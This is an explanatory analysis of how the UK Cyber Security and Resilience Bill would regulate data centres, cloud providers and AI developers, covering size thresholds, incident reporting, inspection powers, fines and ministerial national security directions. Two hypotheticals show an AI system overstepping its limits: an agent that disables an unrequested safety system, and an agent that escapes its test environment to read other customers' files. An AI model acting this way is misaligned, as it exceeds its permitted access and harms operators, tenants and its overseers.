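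The second is an 8 MW site that only its owner uses. It is well above the threshold for a commercial data centre but below the 10 MW threshold for an enterprise one. It could run several thousand AI chips. If the owner used them to develop models for its own purposes, neither Ofcom nor the Information Commission would normally regulate it. If the owner sold access to a model, the Information Commission could regulate it as a cloud provider, and the site might no longer clearly count as an enterprise data centre.

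The third is a 50 MW building that its owner lets to a cloud provider. Ofcom would regulate the owner as the data centre operator. The Information Commission would regulate the cloud provider if its service met the definition of cloud computing or managed services. An AI developer renting from the cloud provider would have duties only if it fell into one of the categories itself. If the cloud provider bought and ran the building, both regulators would oversee it, even with the same machines and models inside.

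### The proposal to designate data centres by risk

Griffiths was also concerned about small sites, and pointed out in the Commons committee that a large data centre kept mainly as a backup could matter less than a smaller one on which many services depend. Narayan agreed that capacity was only a proxy for importance, and replied that the critical supplier rules would partly cover small data centres that supply essential services. Narayan said the government had chosen the thresholds to capture the sites whose failure could do most damage without burdening smaller operators unnecessarily.

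Another amendment Kidron proposed in the Lords would have let Ofcom treat a data centre of any size as meeting the threshold if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have had to consider, in particular, the site's customers and its connections with essential services. Unlike the critical supplier route, the amendment would not have depended on a direct contract with a regulated organisation.

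The existing NIS Regulations may already allow something similar to Kidron's amendment. Regulation 8(3) lets a regulator designate a provider below the normal threshold if an incident would be likely to disrupt the essential service significantly. Clause 5 applies this power to government data centres, which implies that it also covers private ones. The amendment would still have added a clearer test and directed Ofcom's attention to the wider effects on society. But Ofcom might have found the amendment hard to use for a site that trained AI models, because it may have only one customer and no connection to a hospital, bank or power station.

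Kidron tabled both the risk amendment and the AI amendment for Grand Committee, a form of Lords committee stage in which peers don't vote and a single objection blocks a change. The government could therefore block either amendment, and very probably did, since it had already defended the size thresholds in the Commons and later wrote its own amendment on AI. Its factsheet describes the scope as adjustable over time, so ministers could still lower the thresholds if small data centres turned out to be more important than they expected.

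## What the regulator can demand, inspect and punish

A data centre operator that meets the Bill's size threshold would have to protect its site against attacks and breakdowns, register with Ofcom, report serious incidents and let inspectors in. Electricity and water companies already have most of these duties under the NIS Regulations. The Bill would extend them to data centres, set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and raise the maximum fines.

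### What operators must protect

Regulation 10 of the NIS Regulations requires operators of essential services to manage risks to the network and information systems those services rely on. Operators must also try to prevent incidents and limit the damage they do, so that the service keeps running, and must have regard to their regulator's guidance.

A data centre operator provides a building with power, cooling and security, so the systems its service relies on are those that run the building, such as the controls for the chillers and generators, the door passes, the cameras and the operator's own office network. The operator has to stop an intruder from walking into a hall or switching off the cooling remotely. It probably doesn't have to check whether a cloud provider has updated its servers, because the operator could provide the building without those servers. This reading fits a minister's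 explanation in the Lords second reading debate that regulated data centres would "take steps to secure their networks".

The cloud provider has a similar duty for the systems behind its own service, which do include the servers.

The rules don't specify which locks, software or staff checks an operator needs. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* finds the Bill less prescriptive than NIS2, the European Union directive that replaced the one on which the British regulations are based. Most British regulators judge compliance using the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which describes results a company should achieve, such as knowing who can get into a system and noticing when an intruder does. Ofcom will probably use it for data centres too, but would still have to decide what good security means in a building that houses other companies' machines.

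Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineering professor, wanted AI specialists to have a say in these standards. His amendment, in UK Parliament's August list, proposed that cloud providers relying on an AI product should have regard to guidance from the AI Security Institute as well as the Information Commission. This would have given the institute's advice some legal weight with cloud providers, but the amendment didn't mention data centre operators.

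### Registering with Ofcom

Clause 13 of the Bill requires data centre operators to register because the government doesn't know who they all are. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), a transcript of the Commons committee debate, Narayan explains that an operator must send Ofcom its name, address and contact details within three months of coming under the regime, and report any change within seven days. According to Spencer, the three months for a site that is already big enough to be covered would start when clause 4 comes into force.

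Operators must also give the names of their directors. Spencer pointed out that other operators of essential services don't have an equivalent duty.

Cloud and managed service providers would have the same deadlines but would register with the Information Commission. Providers based abroad would have to nominate a UK representative. The Commission would have to share its registers with GCHQ, giving the intelligence agency a list of the main cloud companies serving the country.

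Nobody in the debate mentioned tenants, chips or AI models among the details that a data centre operator must register. Ofcom's register would show who runs a 50 MW site and who sits on the company's board, but Ofcom would probably have to ask whether the site trains AI models or stores bank records.

### Which incidents operators must report

The Bill defines an incident broadly, to include an event merely "capable of having" an adverse effect on the systems that the rules protect. Operators must report only a "data centre incident", which is one that has had, is having, is likely to have or "could have had" a significant impact.

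The words "could have had" cover near misses. Suppose an intruder gets into the cooling controls at the site west of London, and staff remove them before the temperature changes. Nothing has failed and no customer has noticed, but the intruder could have shut down every hall, so the operator should report it.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer and former security minister, tried to narrow both definitions. The amendments in UK Parliament's list would have required an incident to be "likely" to do harm and removed the reference to what could have happened. Operators would not have had to report events that did no harm. But Ofcom would have lost some of its most useful information, since operators who use the same equipment can learn from a near miss at another site.

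The test works less well for thefts from tenants. If thieves force open a rack and take a drive that holds model weights, the operator's security has failed and it should probably report the theft. If the thieves instead copy the weights over the internet with a stolen password, the building's systems work normally throughout and the operator may never find out. The cloud provider might have to report the theft if it affected the provider's own service. A developer outside the regulated categories would have no duty under the Bill to tell anyone.

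In August the government proposed an amendment that could bring more model thefts into the reporting rules. When a cloud provider decides whether an incident is significant, one factor is whether it compromised data relating to users of the provider's service. The amendment would remove the words "users of", so that any data relating to the service would count. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) described the result as a broader test for reporting.

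A developer that sells access to its model counts as a cloud provider. If a thief copied the model's weights but left customers' data alone, the developer could have argued under the earlier wording that the theft had nothing to do with its users. The new wording would require it to take the theft into account, although the incident as a whole would still have to be significant. The government made the same change for managed service providers and to the general test for essential services, but this amendment didn't alter the separate test for data centres.

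### The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines

The current NIS Regulations give an operator up to 72 hours to report an incident. The Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, with both deadlines running from when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

The short first notice identifies the company, the service and the incident, and the full report adds what the company knows about the cause and effects, according to Business Quarter. A data centre operator would send both to Ofcom. The NCSC would also receive them, so the country's main cyber security experts could start helping without waiting for Ofcom to pass them on.

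Three days is often too short to establish how an attacker got in. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, proposed a final report within a month of the full one. According to UK Parliament's list, the final report would have covered the probable root cause, the affected company's response and any effects abroad. If the incident was still going on by then, the company would have sent a progress report instead, followed by a final report within a month of the incident ending.

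Harding's proposal would also have let regulators request an interim report, due within 14 days, and the AI Security Institute could have requested one from cloud providers. The timetable resembles the one in NIS2, so companies operating in both Britain and the EU would have found it familiar. Like Kidron's amendments on scope, Harding's were for Grand Committee, where the government could block them without a vote.

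### Telling customers

After sending its full report, a data centre operator would have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them about it. Cloud and managed service providers would have the same duty. Business Quarter adds that companies would have to keep those customers informed as the incident developed.

At the site west of London, the operator sells to the cloud provider, which sells to the AI developer. If someone broke into a hall, the operator would warn the cloud provider. The cloud provider would then have a duty to warn the developer only if it decided that it had a reportable incident of its own. The developer could be the last to hear, although it has the most to lose if the intruder took its model weights.

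The Bill requires the warning "as soon as reasonably practicable". Harding wanted it sent within 24 hours of the company discovering the incident, with advice on what customers could do. A developer that heard within a day could change its passwords and check whether anyone had copied its model. But after one day a company often doesn't know which customers the incident has affected, so it would have to warn everyone or guess. Many commercial contracts require faster notice anyway, and a large AI developer should be able to insist on it.

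Warnings can also be forged. Fraudsters often send messages that report an attack and ask the reader to change a password. Business Quarter reports that Exclaimer, an email company with a commercial interest in the subject, advises firms to agree on trusted channels in advance.

### Information notices

Regulation 15 of the NIS Regulations allows a regulator to send an operator an information notice, which is a written demand for information that the regulator reasonably requires. The regulator can use a notice to find out about an incident, but also to assess how secure the operator's systems are or check whether the operator has broken the rules. It can also send one to a company that may be above the threshold. The notice must explain what information the regulator wants and why.

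Clause 20 of the Bill revises these powers. DSIT complained in 2023 that it couldn't demand even basic facts about the data centre industry, and the revised powers would fill much of that gap.

Ofcom could use a notice to ask an operator for its rated IT load, floor plans, a list of people with access to each hall and the results of its last security test. It could probably ask for the names of tenants too, because an operator needs to know whose staff it is letting in. Asking what a tenant's chips are computing would usually be pointless, since the operator doesn't know. Ofcom would have a weak case for making the operator find out, unless the answer affected the security of the building.

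### What an inspector can do

Regulation 16 lets the regulator inspect a company, appoint someone else to do it, or direct the company to appoint an inspector the regulator has approved. The company must cooperate and, if the regulator requires it, pay the reasonable costs. Ofcom would gain this power over data centres because their operators would become operators of essential services. The Bill also brings managed service providers and critical suppliers into the enforcement system.

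As currently worded, regulation 16 lets an inspector enter a company's premises, except private homes, "at any reasonable time". The inspector must have reasonable grounds to believe that entry may be "necessary or helpful" for the inspection. The regulation doesn't require a warrant and doesn't mention the use of force. If guards turned an inspector away, the regulator would treat the refusal as a breach and take enforcement action.

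Once inside, the inspector can require the company to leave information or equipment undisturbed, for example to preserve the records of who entered a hall on the night of a theft. This power also covers information held elsewhere, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping its records on a server abroad. The inspector can also "examine, print, copy or remove" documents and information, and examine or remove equipment.

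Inspectors can take statements and carry out tests, or direct the company to carry out the tests. At a data centre, a tester could try to get through a door with a copied pass, attack the cooling controls to see whether anyone notices, or cut the mains supply to check that the generators start. The last is riskier because, if the generators failed, an AI developer would lose any training done since it last saved its model, and a hospital using the same building could lose its records system.

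Regulation 16 contains several limits on the inspector:

- The purpose must be to check whether a company is complying with the regulations, or to gather evidence that it isn't.
- Anything the inspector preserves, copies or removes must be relevant to that purpose, and the inspector may hold it only for as long as necessary.
- Before taking such a step, the inspector must try to make sure that the company can still carry out its own duties under the regulations.
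- The inspector must keep removed items secure and, where practicable, leave a notice identifying them.

The limits on relevance and necessity leave much to the inspector, who judges how long is necessary and whose power covers anything he or she "considers" relevant. A court could intervene if the inspector's view was irrational, but not merely because it disagreed.

### Whether an inspector could take a tenant's servers

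No court appears to have decided whether "information" or "equipment" in regulation 16 includes machines owned by a data centre's customer. The question has hardly arisen, because the regulations don't yet cover data centres.

Ofcom could argue that the wording has no exception for other people's property. A rack of AI chips is equipment, and model weights are information in the ordinary sense. If someone used a tenant's server to attack the building's door system, the server would be relevant to whether the operator had protected that system, and examining it might be the only way to find out what happened.

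The operator and the tenant would have good arguments against giving Ofcom access to the tenant's servers. An inspection under regulation 16 must be about a company's compliance with the regulations, and in Ofcom's case that company is the operator. In most inspections, Ofcom would learn nothing about the operator's guards or generators from a tenant's servers. The power of entry applies to the regulated company's premises, and if the cloud provider's lease gives it exclusive use of a hall, the hall may count as the provider's premises instead. The operator also can't hand over files it has no means of opening.

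British courts usually expect clear words before they accept that Parliament has allowed officials to interfere with private property. A tenant that has done nothing wrong and isn't the target of the inspection could make a strong case for reading Ofcom's powers narrowly. Most likely, Ofcom could look at a tenant's equipment from the outside, and preserve it as evidence after an incident in which the equipment played a part, but could not routinely open it or take it away.

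The Information Commission would have a better claim to inspect the servers if the cloud provider were within its remit, because the provider's service relies on those machines and the Commission would have to check their security. Even then, an inspector would rarely need the model weights, since the provider's access records, its settings and an interview with its engineers are usually enough to judge its security.

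Copying the weights would also increase the risk the rules are meant to reduce, because thieves could then steal them from the regulator too. The inspector must keep removed material secure, which would be expensive for a model worth billions of pounds. Encryption could make a copy useless, but even without it, a sensible inspector would examine the records on site and leave the model where it was.

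An AI developer outside the regulated categories has no duty under regulation 16 to give an inspector access to its offices or model. The regulator could ask the developer for help after an incident, and most developers would have commercial reasons to agree.

### Enforcement notices, fines and appeals

If Ofcom found a failing, it would first have to inform the company of the alleged failure and consider its reply. It could then serve an enforcement notice setting out what the company had done wrong and what it must do to put it right. If the company ignored the notice, Ofcom could fine it or ask a court to order it to comply.

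An enforcement notice must address a breach of the operator's own duties. Ofcom could order an operator to replace a faulty pass system or separate its cooling controls from the internet. It couldn't use a notice to stop a tenant from training a dangerous model if the building was properly secure.

The largest fine under the current NIS Regulations is £17 million. Clause 21 of the Bill, as introduced, sets two new maximums. For more serious breaches, such as neglecting the security duty or failing to report an incident, the limit is £17 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For less serious breaches, such as failing to register, it is £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

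| Worldwide turnover | Maximum for more serious breaches | Maximum for less serious breaches |
|---|---|---|
| £300 million | £17 million (4% would be only £12 million) | £10 million (2% would be only £6 million) |
| £2 billion | £80 million | £40 million |

The maximum fine for a serious breach is £17 million until turnover passes £425 million, above which 4% of turnover is the higher figure. Smaller companies can therefore be fined a larger share of their turnover, up to nearly 6% for the company with a turnover of £300 million.

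The maximum penalty could depend heavily on whether the turnover of one company or its whole group counts. Many operators set up a separate company for each site. If a company with a turnover of £300 million belonged to a group with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum for a serious breach would be £17 million if only the company's turnover counted and £80 million if the whole group's did. Clause 21 applies the percentage to an "undertaking", a term that in competition law can cover several companies under common control, so having separate subsidiaries may not limit a large group's exposure.

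These figures are maximums, and a regulator must set a fine that is appropriate and proportionate. Even a large fine might not worry the owner of an AI campus much. A fine of £17 million is less than 0.2% of the £10 billion planned for the Blyth campus. The owner would probably lose more money if customers left after a public finding of poor security.

A company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body, against an enforcement notice, a fine or a decision to designate it. It can argue that the regulator got an important fact wrong, broke procedural rules, made a legal error or acted unreasonably. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether the decision was lawful and rational rather than remaking it. It can suspend the decision while it considers the appeal.

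The current right of appeal doesn't cover information notices or a decision to carry out an inspection. A company that objected to either could ask the High Court for judicial review, but an inspector might take equipment away before a judge heard the case. This matters most to tenants, because a cloud provider whose server Ofcom took while inspecting the building would not be the company under investigation. It would have no appeal of its own and could only seek judicial review.

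### Who else would see the information

An incident report from an AI data centre could reveal where the most valuable chips are, who uses them and how an intruder reached them. Regulators can already share information with each other, the NCSC and law enforcement bodies for purposes that include national security and investigating crime. The information they share must be relevant and proportionate to the purpose. Clause 18 of the Bill would rewrite and widen these rules.

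*The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says regulators could tell foreign authorities about an incident likely to have a significant impact in their country. They could also tell the public if doing so would help manage the incident, prevent another or otherwise serve the public interest. The firm warns that sending reports to the government's cyber agency makes wider government intervention more likely when an incident threatens national security. This might give operators a reason to keep their reports brief, although a late or incomplete report could lead to a fine.

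Sharing incident reports with foreign governments carries a further risk. A British company's report might name an employee whom it suspects of helping the attackers. Once a foreign prosecutor has the report, a British regulator has little control over how the prosecutor uses it or whether the employee gets a fair hearing.

Telecompaper reports that in October the government proposed restricting international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The EEA has 30 members, so the proposal would allow sharing with partners in 35 foreign countries. It would exclude China and Russia, but also friendly countries with large technology industries, such as Japan and South Korea.

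An official can check a list of countries in seconds, without having to assess another country's courts during an emergency. But the list doesn't protect the suspected employee if the prosecutor is in a listed country. It also makes little difference to the largest American AI developers, whose government is on the list.

### The October amendment on AI incidents

The government's other October amendment deals with incidents that an AI system causes or helps cause. A week before tabling it, Narayan told MPs that the government wanted "AI cyber and loss of control risks" to be better understood. Loss of control here means an AI agent acting beyond its instructions. Narayan mentioned three possible changes: reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risks that spread across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

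If an electricity company used an AI agent to maintain its network, and the agent disabled a safety system that nobody had told it to touch, the company would have to report the incident. Its regulator could inspect the company's computers and read the agent's instructions. But the cause might be how a developer in California trained the model, and the regulator couldn't inspect the developer unless the developer fell into one of the regulated categories.

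On Smith's broad reading, the amendment would close this gap, and the government could punish a developer that refused to cooperate. British inspectors have no right to enter an office in California without the agreement of the United States, so the useful powers against a foreign developer would be to demand information and tests, and to penalise its British business if it refused.

Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them if it regulates too heavily. The article cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The finding doesn't show how companies would respond to a power that the government uses only after something has gone wrong. Such a power should deter them less than having to get approval before every release.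 If ministers used the power for routine testing, Smith's objection would be much stronger.

The government's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical specialists who could do the tests. According to Narayan, they were testing the latest models in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan also said that ministers had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release. The institute therefore depends on the companies' cooperation. Ofcom would have legal powers over data centres but no comparable expertise in AI models. The amendment could help to combine the institute's expertise with Ofcom's powers, depending on which body the later regulations put in charge.

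### Cost and duplication

Companies that run both a data centre and a cloud service have the best case for complaining about duplicate reporting. If hackers got into both the building's controls and the cloud systems, the company would have to report to Ofcom about the building and to the Information Commission about the cloud service, while its engineers were trying to get the hackers out. If the hackers also took personal data, the company would usually have to report to the Commission again under data protection law, which has its own 72-hour deadline.

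The government has already answered one objection by removing the Secretary of State as a second regulator of data centres. Regulators can also share reports. Before taking enforcement action, they must consider whether the company also faces action under another law for the same failure, which makes two full fines less likely. The company still has to complete each set of forms.

Regulators could also charge operators the full cost of their work under the NIS Regulations, according to *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations* by ADS, the trade body for aerospace, defence and security companies. Regulators would have to show how they spent the money. Hogan Lovells says the fees could include a periodic charge for general oversight, so an operator might pay even in a year without an inspection.

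The effect on a company would depend on how Ofcom divided the cost among operators. A flat fee would hardly matter to the owner of a 50 MW campus but could hurt the owner of a 1 MW site with a few dozen customers. A fee based on rated IT load would be fairer to small operators, and Ofcom would need to know each site's load anyway. The main argument for charging the industry is the one DSIT made in 2023, that a serious failure can cost the country far more than it costs the operator. It is reasonable for the companies that create this risk to pay for checking it, and they can pass on some of the cost to their customers.

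### Whether Ofcom is ready

Ofcom would have to supervise an industry that no British regulator has supervised before. Its telecoms experience is relevant, since telecoms networks also depend on guarded buildings with backup power. But visiting each of the 250 or more co-location sites in DSIT's 2023 estimate once a year would require about five inspections a week.

Ofcom will almost certainly not visit every operator. It could start with the ten largest and use information notices for the rest. Regulation 16 would also let it hire outside inspectors or make operators appoint them. This would only partly ease the staff shortage that Spencer raised in committee, because the outside firms and the other regulators recruit from the same small pool of specialists. There are 12 regulators in all, according to Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus*.

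In November 2026, the Lords' National Resilience Committee, which asked for better-resourced regulators, concluded that the government's legislative programme was still "not keeping pace" with the problems its inquiry had found, as Martin reported. Ofcom has some time to prepare because the duties won't start at Royal Assent, and registration gives it a manageable first task. But for at least the first three months after clause 4 takes effect, Ofcom may not have a complete list of the buildings it is supposed to inspect.

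## National security directions to data centre operators

Part 4 of the Bill would let ministers give data centre operators national security directions, which are binding orders that the operator may have to keep secret. Ofcom could make an operator put right a breach of its duties, but ministers could also act when there has been no breach, for example if a foreign intelligence service has got into the network of an operator that followed every rule.

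The UK government's factsheet on national security directions describes attackers preparing for disruptive attacks later. If this happened in Britain today, ministers would have no legal power to direct the affected companies, and the NCSC could only advise them.

The power to give these directions is in clause 43, and the Commons seems to have kept its core wording. In August 2026 the government proposed amendments in the Lords that would widen the power considerably. Business Quarter's report on the Commons debate of 24 November doesn't mention Part 4, so it isn't clear which of these changes both Houses have accepted. Most are probably in the current text, because a government's amendments to its own Bill usually pass.

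### The risk that must exist

In the version of the Bill that the UK Parliament published in November 2025, a minister can give a direction only if a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. The minister must also consider the direction necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security.

UK Parliament's list of the August amendments defines "compromise" broadly, repeating a definition from Part 3 of the Bill. The term covers anything that compromises a system's security, availability, functionality or reliability, as well as unauthorised access, lost data and anything that makes unauthorised access possible. A minister could therefore act on a software flaw that nobody had yet exploited, or on a problem that involved no attacker, such as a cooling fault that threatened to shut down a site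 the armed forces relied on.

A direction must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out some orders. If an operator had already agreed to fix a flaw by Friday, a minister would struggle to show that an order to do so was necessary. Closing a 50 MW site to deal with one infected door controller would be disproportionate. But the test is whether the minister "considers" the direction necessary and proportionate, so a court would ask only whether the minister could reasonably have reached that view, and British judges give ministers wide discretion on national security.

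One of the August amendments also requires a direction to aim to eliminate, reduce or mitigate the risk that justified it, so a minister couldn't, for example, use a flaw in an operator's network to justify making the operator reserve space for British AI companies.

Clause 43 also provides that the risk to national security need not involve an essential service. For sites that train AI models, this means a minister could act to stop the theft of a model that would help a hostile state attack Britain, even if the theft disrupted no essential service.

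### What a direction could require

A direction can require a company to do, or not do, "a particular thing". Clause 43 lists eight kinds of requirement. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Kind of requirement | Example at a data centre |
|---|---|
| Managing computer systems | Move the cooling controls to a separate network |
| Reducing risks to an essential activity or the supplies it depends on | Keep extra backup generators on site |
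| Providing information, including on compliance | Send a daily log of everyone who entered a hall |
| Prohibiting or restricting the use of goods, services or facilities | Stop using a remote maintenance service |
| Prohibiting the installation of goods or the taking up of services | Cancel the planned installation of new cameras |
| Removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities, or modifying services | Disconnect a door controller that an intruder has taken over |
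| Appointing a skilled person | Hire a specialist to find and remove an intruder |
| Acting, or not acting, in the UK or abroad | Make an overseas support team close its remote access |

The words "in particular" come before the list, so a minister could order something that isn't on it. But the order must be specific. An order to "make your site secure" would be too vague to count as a particular thing, and the operator couldn't know when it had complied.

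The Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick wanted the list to explicitly mention removing, disabling or modifying hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), a transcript of the Commons committee debate on 10 February. The existing wording refers to "goods or facilities", and English courts have often doubted whether software sent over a network counts as goods. Chadwick's version would have been clearer, but a minister could probably use the general words to have a program removed.

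A skilled person is an expert in the security of computer systems who helps the company comply. The company needs the minister's written approval before appointing one, even if hiring an expert was its own idea, and the minister can rely on a list that GCHQ publishes. This stops a company from hiring a consultant whom the intelligence agencies don't trust. It could also delay the company's response to an emergency if its usual security firm isn't on the list.

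A direction must state when it takes effect. If it requires the company to do something, it must also allow a reasonable period for doing it. No such period applies to an order to stop doing something, so an AI company could be ordered to halt a training run immediately, whereas an order to move the run elsewhere would have to allow time for the move. The difference could be worth a lot of money to the company.

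### Who could receive one

As introduced, clause 43 applies only to "regulated persons", which include data centre operators above the size thresholds, regulated cloud and managed service providers, and critical suppliers. It leaves out most data centres below the thresholds and any AI developer that is only training a model.

The August amendments would widen clause 43 by letting ministers make regulations naming other people, or types of people, who could receive directions. For companies that currently have no duties under the Bill, this could matter as much as the package's potential ban on buying from risky suppliers, which Woollacott (2026) highlighted in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*.

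To be named, a person must carry on an essential activity in the UK or provide essential goods or services. An activity is essential if the minister considers it essential to the economy, or to the day-to-day functioning of society, in any part of the country. Goods and services are essential if an essential activity would be at risk of disruption without them. The definitions have no size threshold and don't require a direct contract with a regulated company.

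The owner of a 0.8 MW data centre that hosts a hospital's records could clearly be named, as could the only firm able to repair a particular cooling system. An AI developer could be named if electricity companies relied on its model to balance supply and demand. Naming a developer whose model was still in training and had no users would be harder, though a minister might argue that AI development as a whole had become essential to the economy.

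Ministers would have to consult, as far as was reasonably practicable, before making these regulations, and notify anyone named in them. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations in draft. In urgent cases ministers could make them immediately, but they would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days.

The 28-day period could last much longer than four weeks, because the count stops whenever either House is adjourned for more than four days. For example, ministers might make urgent regulations on 20 July, the day before Parliament rises for the summer. If both Houses then sat for the first half of September and broke for the party conferences until mid-October, the regulations could stay in force until late October without a vote.

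If Parliament let the regulations lapse, anything already done under them would remain valid, and ministers could make new ones. It is less clear whether a company would have to keep obeying a direction it received before the lapse. The government could argue that the direction continues because it was valid when given. The company could reply that clause 43 no longer covers it. If the company had already deleted a file or dismantled a rack as directed, winning this argument would be too late to prevent the loss.

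Another August amendment would extend all of the Secretary of State's functions in Part 4 to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who is usually a senior minister in the Cabinet Office. The change makes practical sense after the July reorganisation, because the Cabinet Office now has the government's AI specialists and already coordinates emergency responses. An operator could then receive directions from two ministers, who would need to make sure their directions didn't conflict.

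### Consultation and secrecy

Before giving a direction, a minister must consult the company that will receive it and anyone else the minister considers appropriate, as far as this is reasonably practicable. Consultation is useful to both sides because officials may not know, for example, that switching off a pump would also cut cooling to a neighbouring hall. The minister can skip consultation, or leave out some or all of the reasons for the direction, if consulting or giving those reasons would be contrary to the interests of national security.

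The minister can also forbid the company, and anyone the minister consults, to reveal a direction's contents or existence if the minister considers this necessary and proportionate. Secrecy makes sense because intruders who learned that the government had found them could destroy the evidence or attack sooner.

In the most secret cases, an operator could receive an order without warning or explanation and be unable to tell the affected customer. If the order was to disconnect a hall, the cloud provider renting it would find its machines offline and might reasonably blame the operator. Clause 43 has no express exception for telling a lawyer, an insurer or a parent company abroad. The operator would have to ask the minister for permission to consult a lawyer, though the minister would almost certainly agree, because refusing would invite a court challenge.

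Clause 43 doesn't include a right of appeal or any compensation. A company that objected could ask the High Court for judicial review, and the government could ask the court to hear secret evidence in a closed session. A security-cleared lawyer would represent the company's interests there but generally couldn't discuss the secret material with the company. The company would have to obey the direction in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

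### When a direction conflicts with other duties

A direction could require something that another law forbids. For example, the minister might tell an operator to leave a compromised system running for a few days so that the NCSC can watch the intruder and learn what they were after. But the NIS Regulations require the operator to manage risks to that system.

Clause 44 gives the direction priority over another duty only after the minister has decided that the company can't reasonably comply with both and has told it so. The other duty then stops applying only where it conflicts with the direction. The operator in the example could leave that one system alone, but would still have to protect the rest of the site. The minister must also tell the regulator, unless doing so would be contrary to national security, because the regulator might otherwise penalise the operator for following the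 direction.

The protection covers only regulatory requirements set by legislation and doesn't mention contracts, so a customer cut off without explanation could still sue the operator. The operator would have a good defence, because English law doesn't usually hold a company liable for failing to do what a statute forbids, and many hosting contracts say the same. But the operator might still have to argue about refunds while unable to show the customer the order.

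Clause 44 also can't release a company from foreign law. If a British minister ordered an American cloud provider to preserve data that an American court had told it to delete, the company would have to break one country's law or persuade one of the governments to give way.

### Inspections and fines

Under clause 45, a minister could require Ofcom to gather information on whether a data centre operator was obeying a direction and to report back, once or at regular intervals. Ofcom would have to comply but could decide how to do so. Before disclosing a report, the minister would have to consider leaving out anything that might seriously harm a company or reveal someone's private affairs.

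Clause 46 gives the minister a separate power to demand information. The minister could send a notice to any "person", whereas Ofcom could use its own power under this clause only on a company covered by the regime. The minister could demand only information reasonably required for using the Part 4 powers or deciding whether to use them. The information could be stored anywhere in the world, and the minister could require the recipient to create it. The clause protects confidential legal advice.

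An AI developer with no duties under the NIS Regulations could therefore receive a notice. To judge whether the theft of a model would endanger the country, the minister could use the notice to ask what the model can do, where its copies are and who has access to them. The words "obtain or generate information" might allow the minister to require new tests of the model, provided the results were needed for a decision about a direction. A developer in another country could ignore the notice more easily than one with British staff and customers.

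The inspection power in clause 47 is narrower in one respect than Ofcom's ordinary power to inspect, because it can only be used to check whether a company has complied with a direction, or with a later decision confirming a breach. A minister couldn't use it to look around a data centre before giving a direction. Once there is a direction, though, its contents determine what is relevant to the inspection. If a minister ordered a cloud provider to disconnect a set of AI chips, an inspector would have a much better reason to examine those chips than Ofcom would on a routine visit.

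As with Ofcom's routine inspections, the minister could send an outside inspector or make the company appoint one, and could charge the company the reasonable costs.

If a company disobeyed, the minister could serve a notice of contravention and then a decision confirming the breach. The maximum fine for disobeying a direction appears to be £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum would be £200 million, compared with £80 million for the most serious ordinary breaches. The August amendments also clarify that hiring a skilled person without approval can lead to a penalty. Clause 52 deals separately with companies that break a secrecy requirement.

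### Directions to Ofcom

Clause 53 would let ministers direct the regulators themselves when necessary and proportionate for national security. The UK government's *power to direct regulators* describes the aim as responding to a sudden increase in the threat to a single organisation, a sector or the whole economy. Ministers could have a regulator advise its sector to adopt stricter measures, instead of writing to every company.

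A minister's power to direct Ofcom could suit data centres well. If the NCSC discovered that a hostile state was breaking into a certain type of cooling control, a minister could direct Ofcom to give every operator guidance on protecting those controls, and operators would have to take it into account.

*Clause 53*, a transcript of another committee debate on TheyWorkForYou, describes this as a power over how regulators exercise their functions under the NIS Regulations. A minister could therefore use it to influence which sites Ofcom inspects first, but not to give Ofcom new powers over tenants or AI models.

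### Isolating AI chips and cutting off a customer

Suppose intruders have broken into the AI chips at the site west of London and are copying the developer's weights. A minister could very probably order the cloud provider to disconnect those chips from the internet. The theft compromises a system that the provider relies on, and disconnecting part of a system is a way of managing it. ADS also reads the power as letting ministers order the isolation of high-risk systems.

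The cloud provider could object that the chips aren't connected with any essential activity, since it rents them to a single developer for training. Under the August wording, the compromised system must be one that the company uses for an essential activity or for essential goods or services, or one "associated" with such a system. The objection is weak if the chips share a network with the provider's ordinary cloud service, and much stronger if they are completely separate.

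The minister could instead direct the data centre operator, which could cut the hall's power or its network cables. But the intruders in this example haven't touched the operator's systems, so the minister would have to show that the break-in also threatened those systems. Switching off the whole hall would also be hard to justify if the cloud provider could disconnect the affected racks in ten minutes.

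The list in clause 43 deals mainly with what a company uses rather than whom it serves, and it doesn't include cutting off a customer. The general power to stop a company from doing "a particular thing" could cover serving a customer, but its use would depend on whether removing the customer reduced the risk. Removal would plainly reduce the risk if attackers had taken over the customer's account and were using it to reach other tenants. If ministers simply disliked a customer's links with a foreign government, they would need evidence that its presence threatened the security of the provider's systems. The August amendments set separate rules for directions about suppliers, but an AI developer renting chips is the cloud provider's customer, not its supplier.

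### Stopping a model from running

A cloud provider can usually stop a customer's work without knowing exactly what the machines are computing, so it could carry out an order to stop a training run. The order would be lawful if the run was part of a compromise. For example, if an AI agent escaped its developer's test environment and started reading other customers' files, this would be unauthorised access whether or not a person had told the agent to do it, and the minister could order the provider to shut the agent down.

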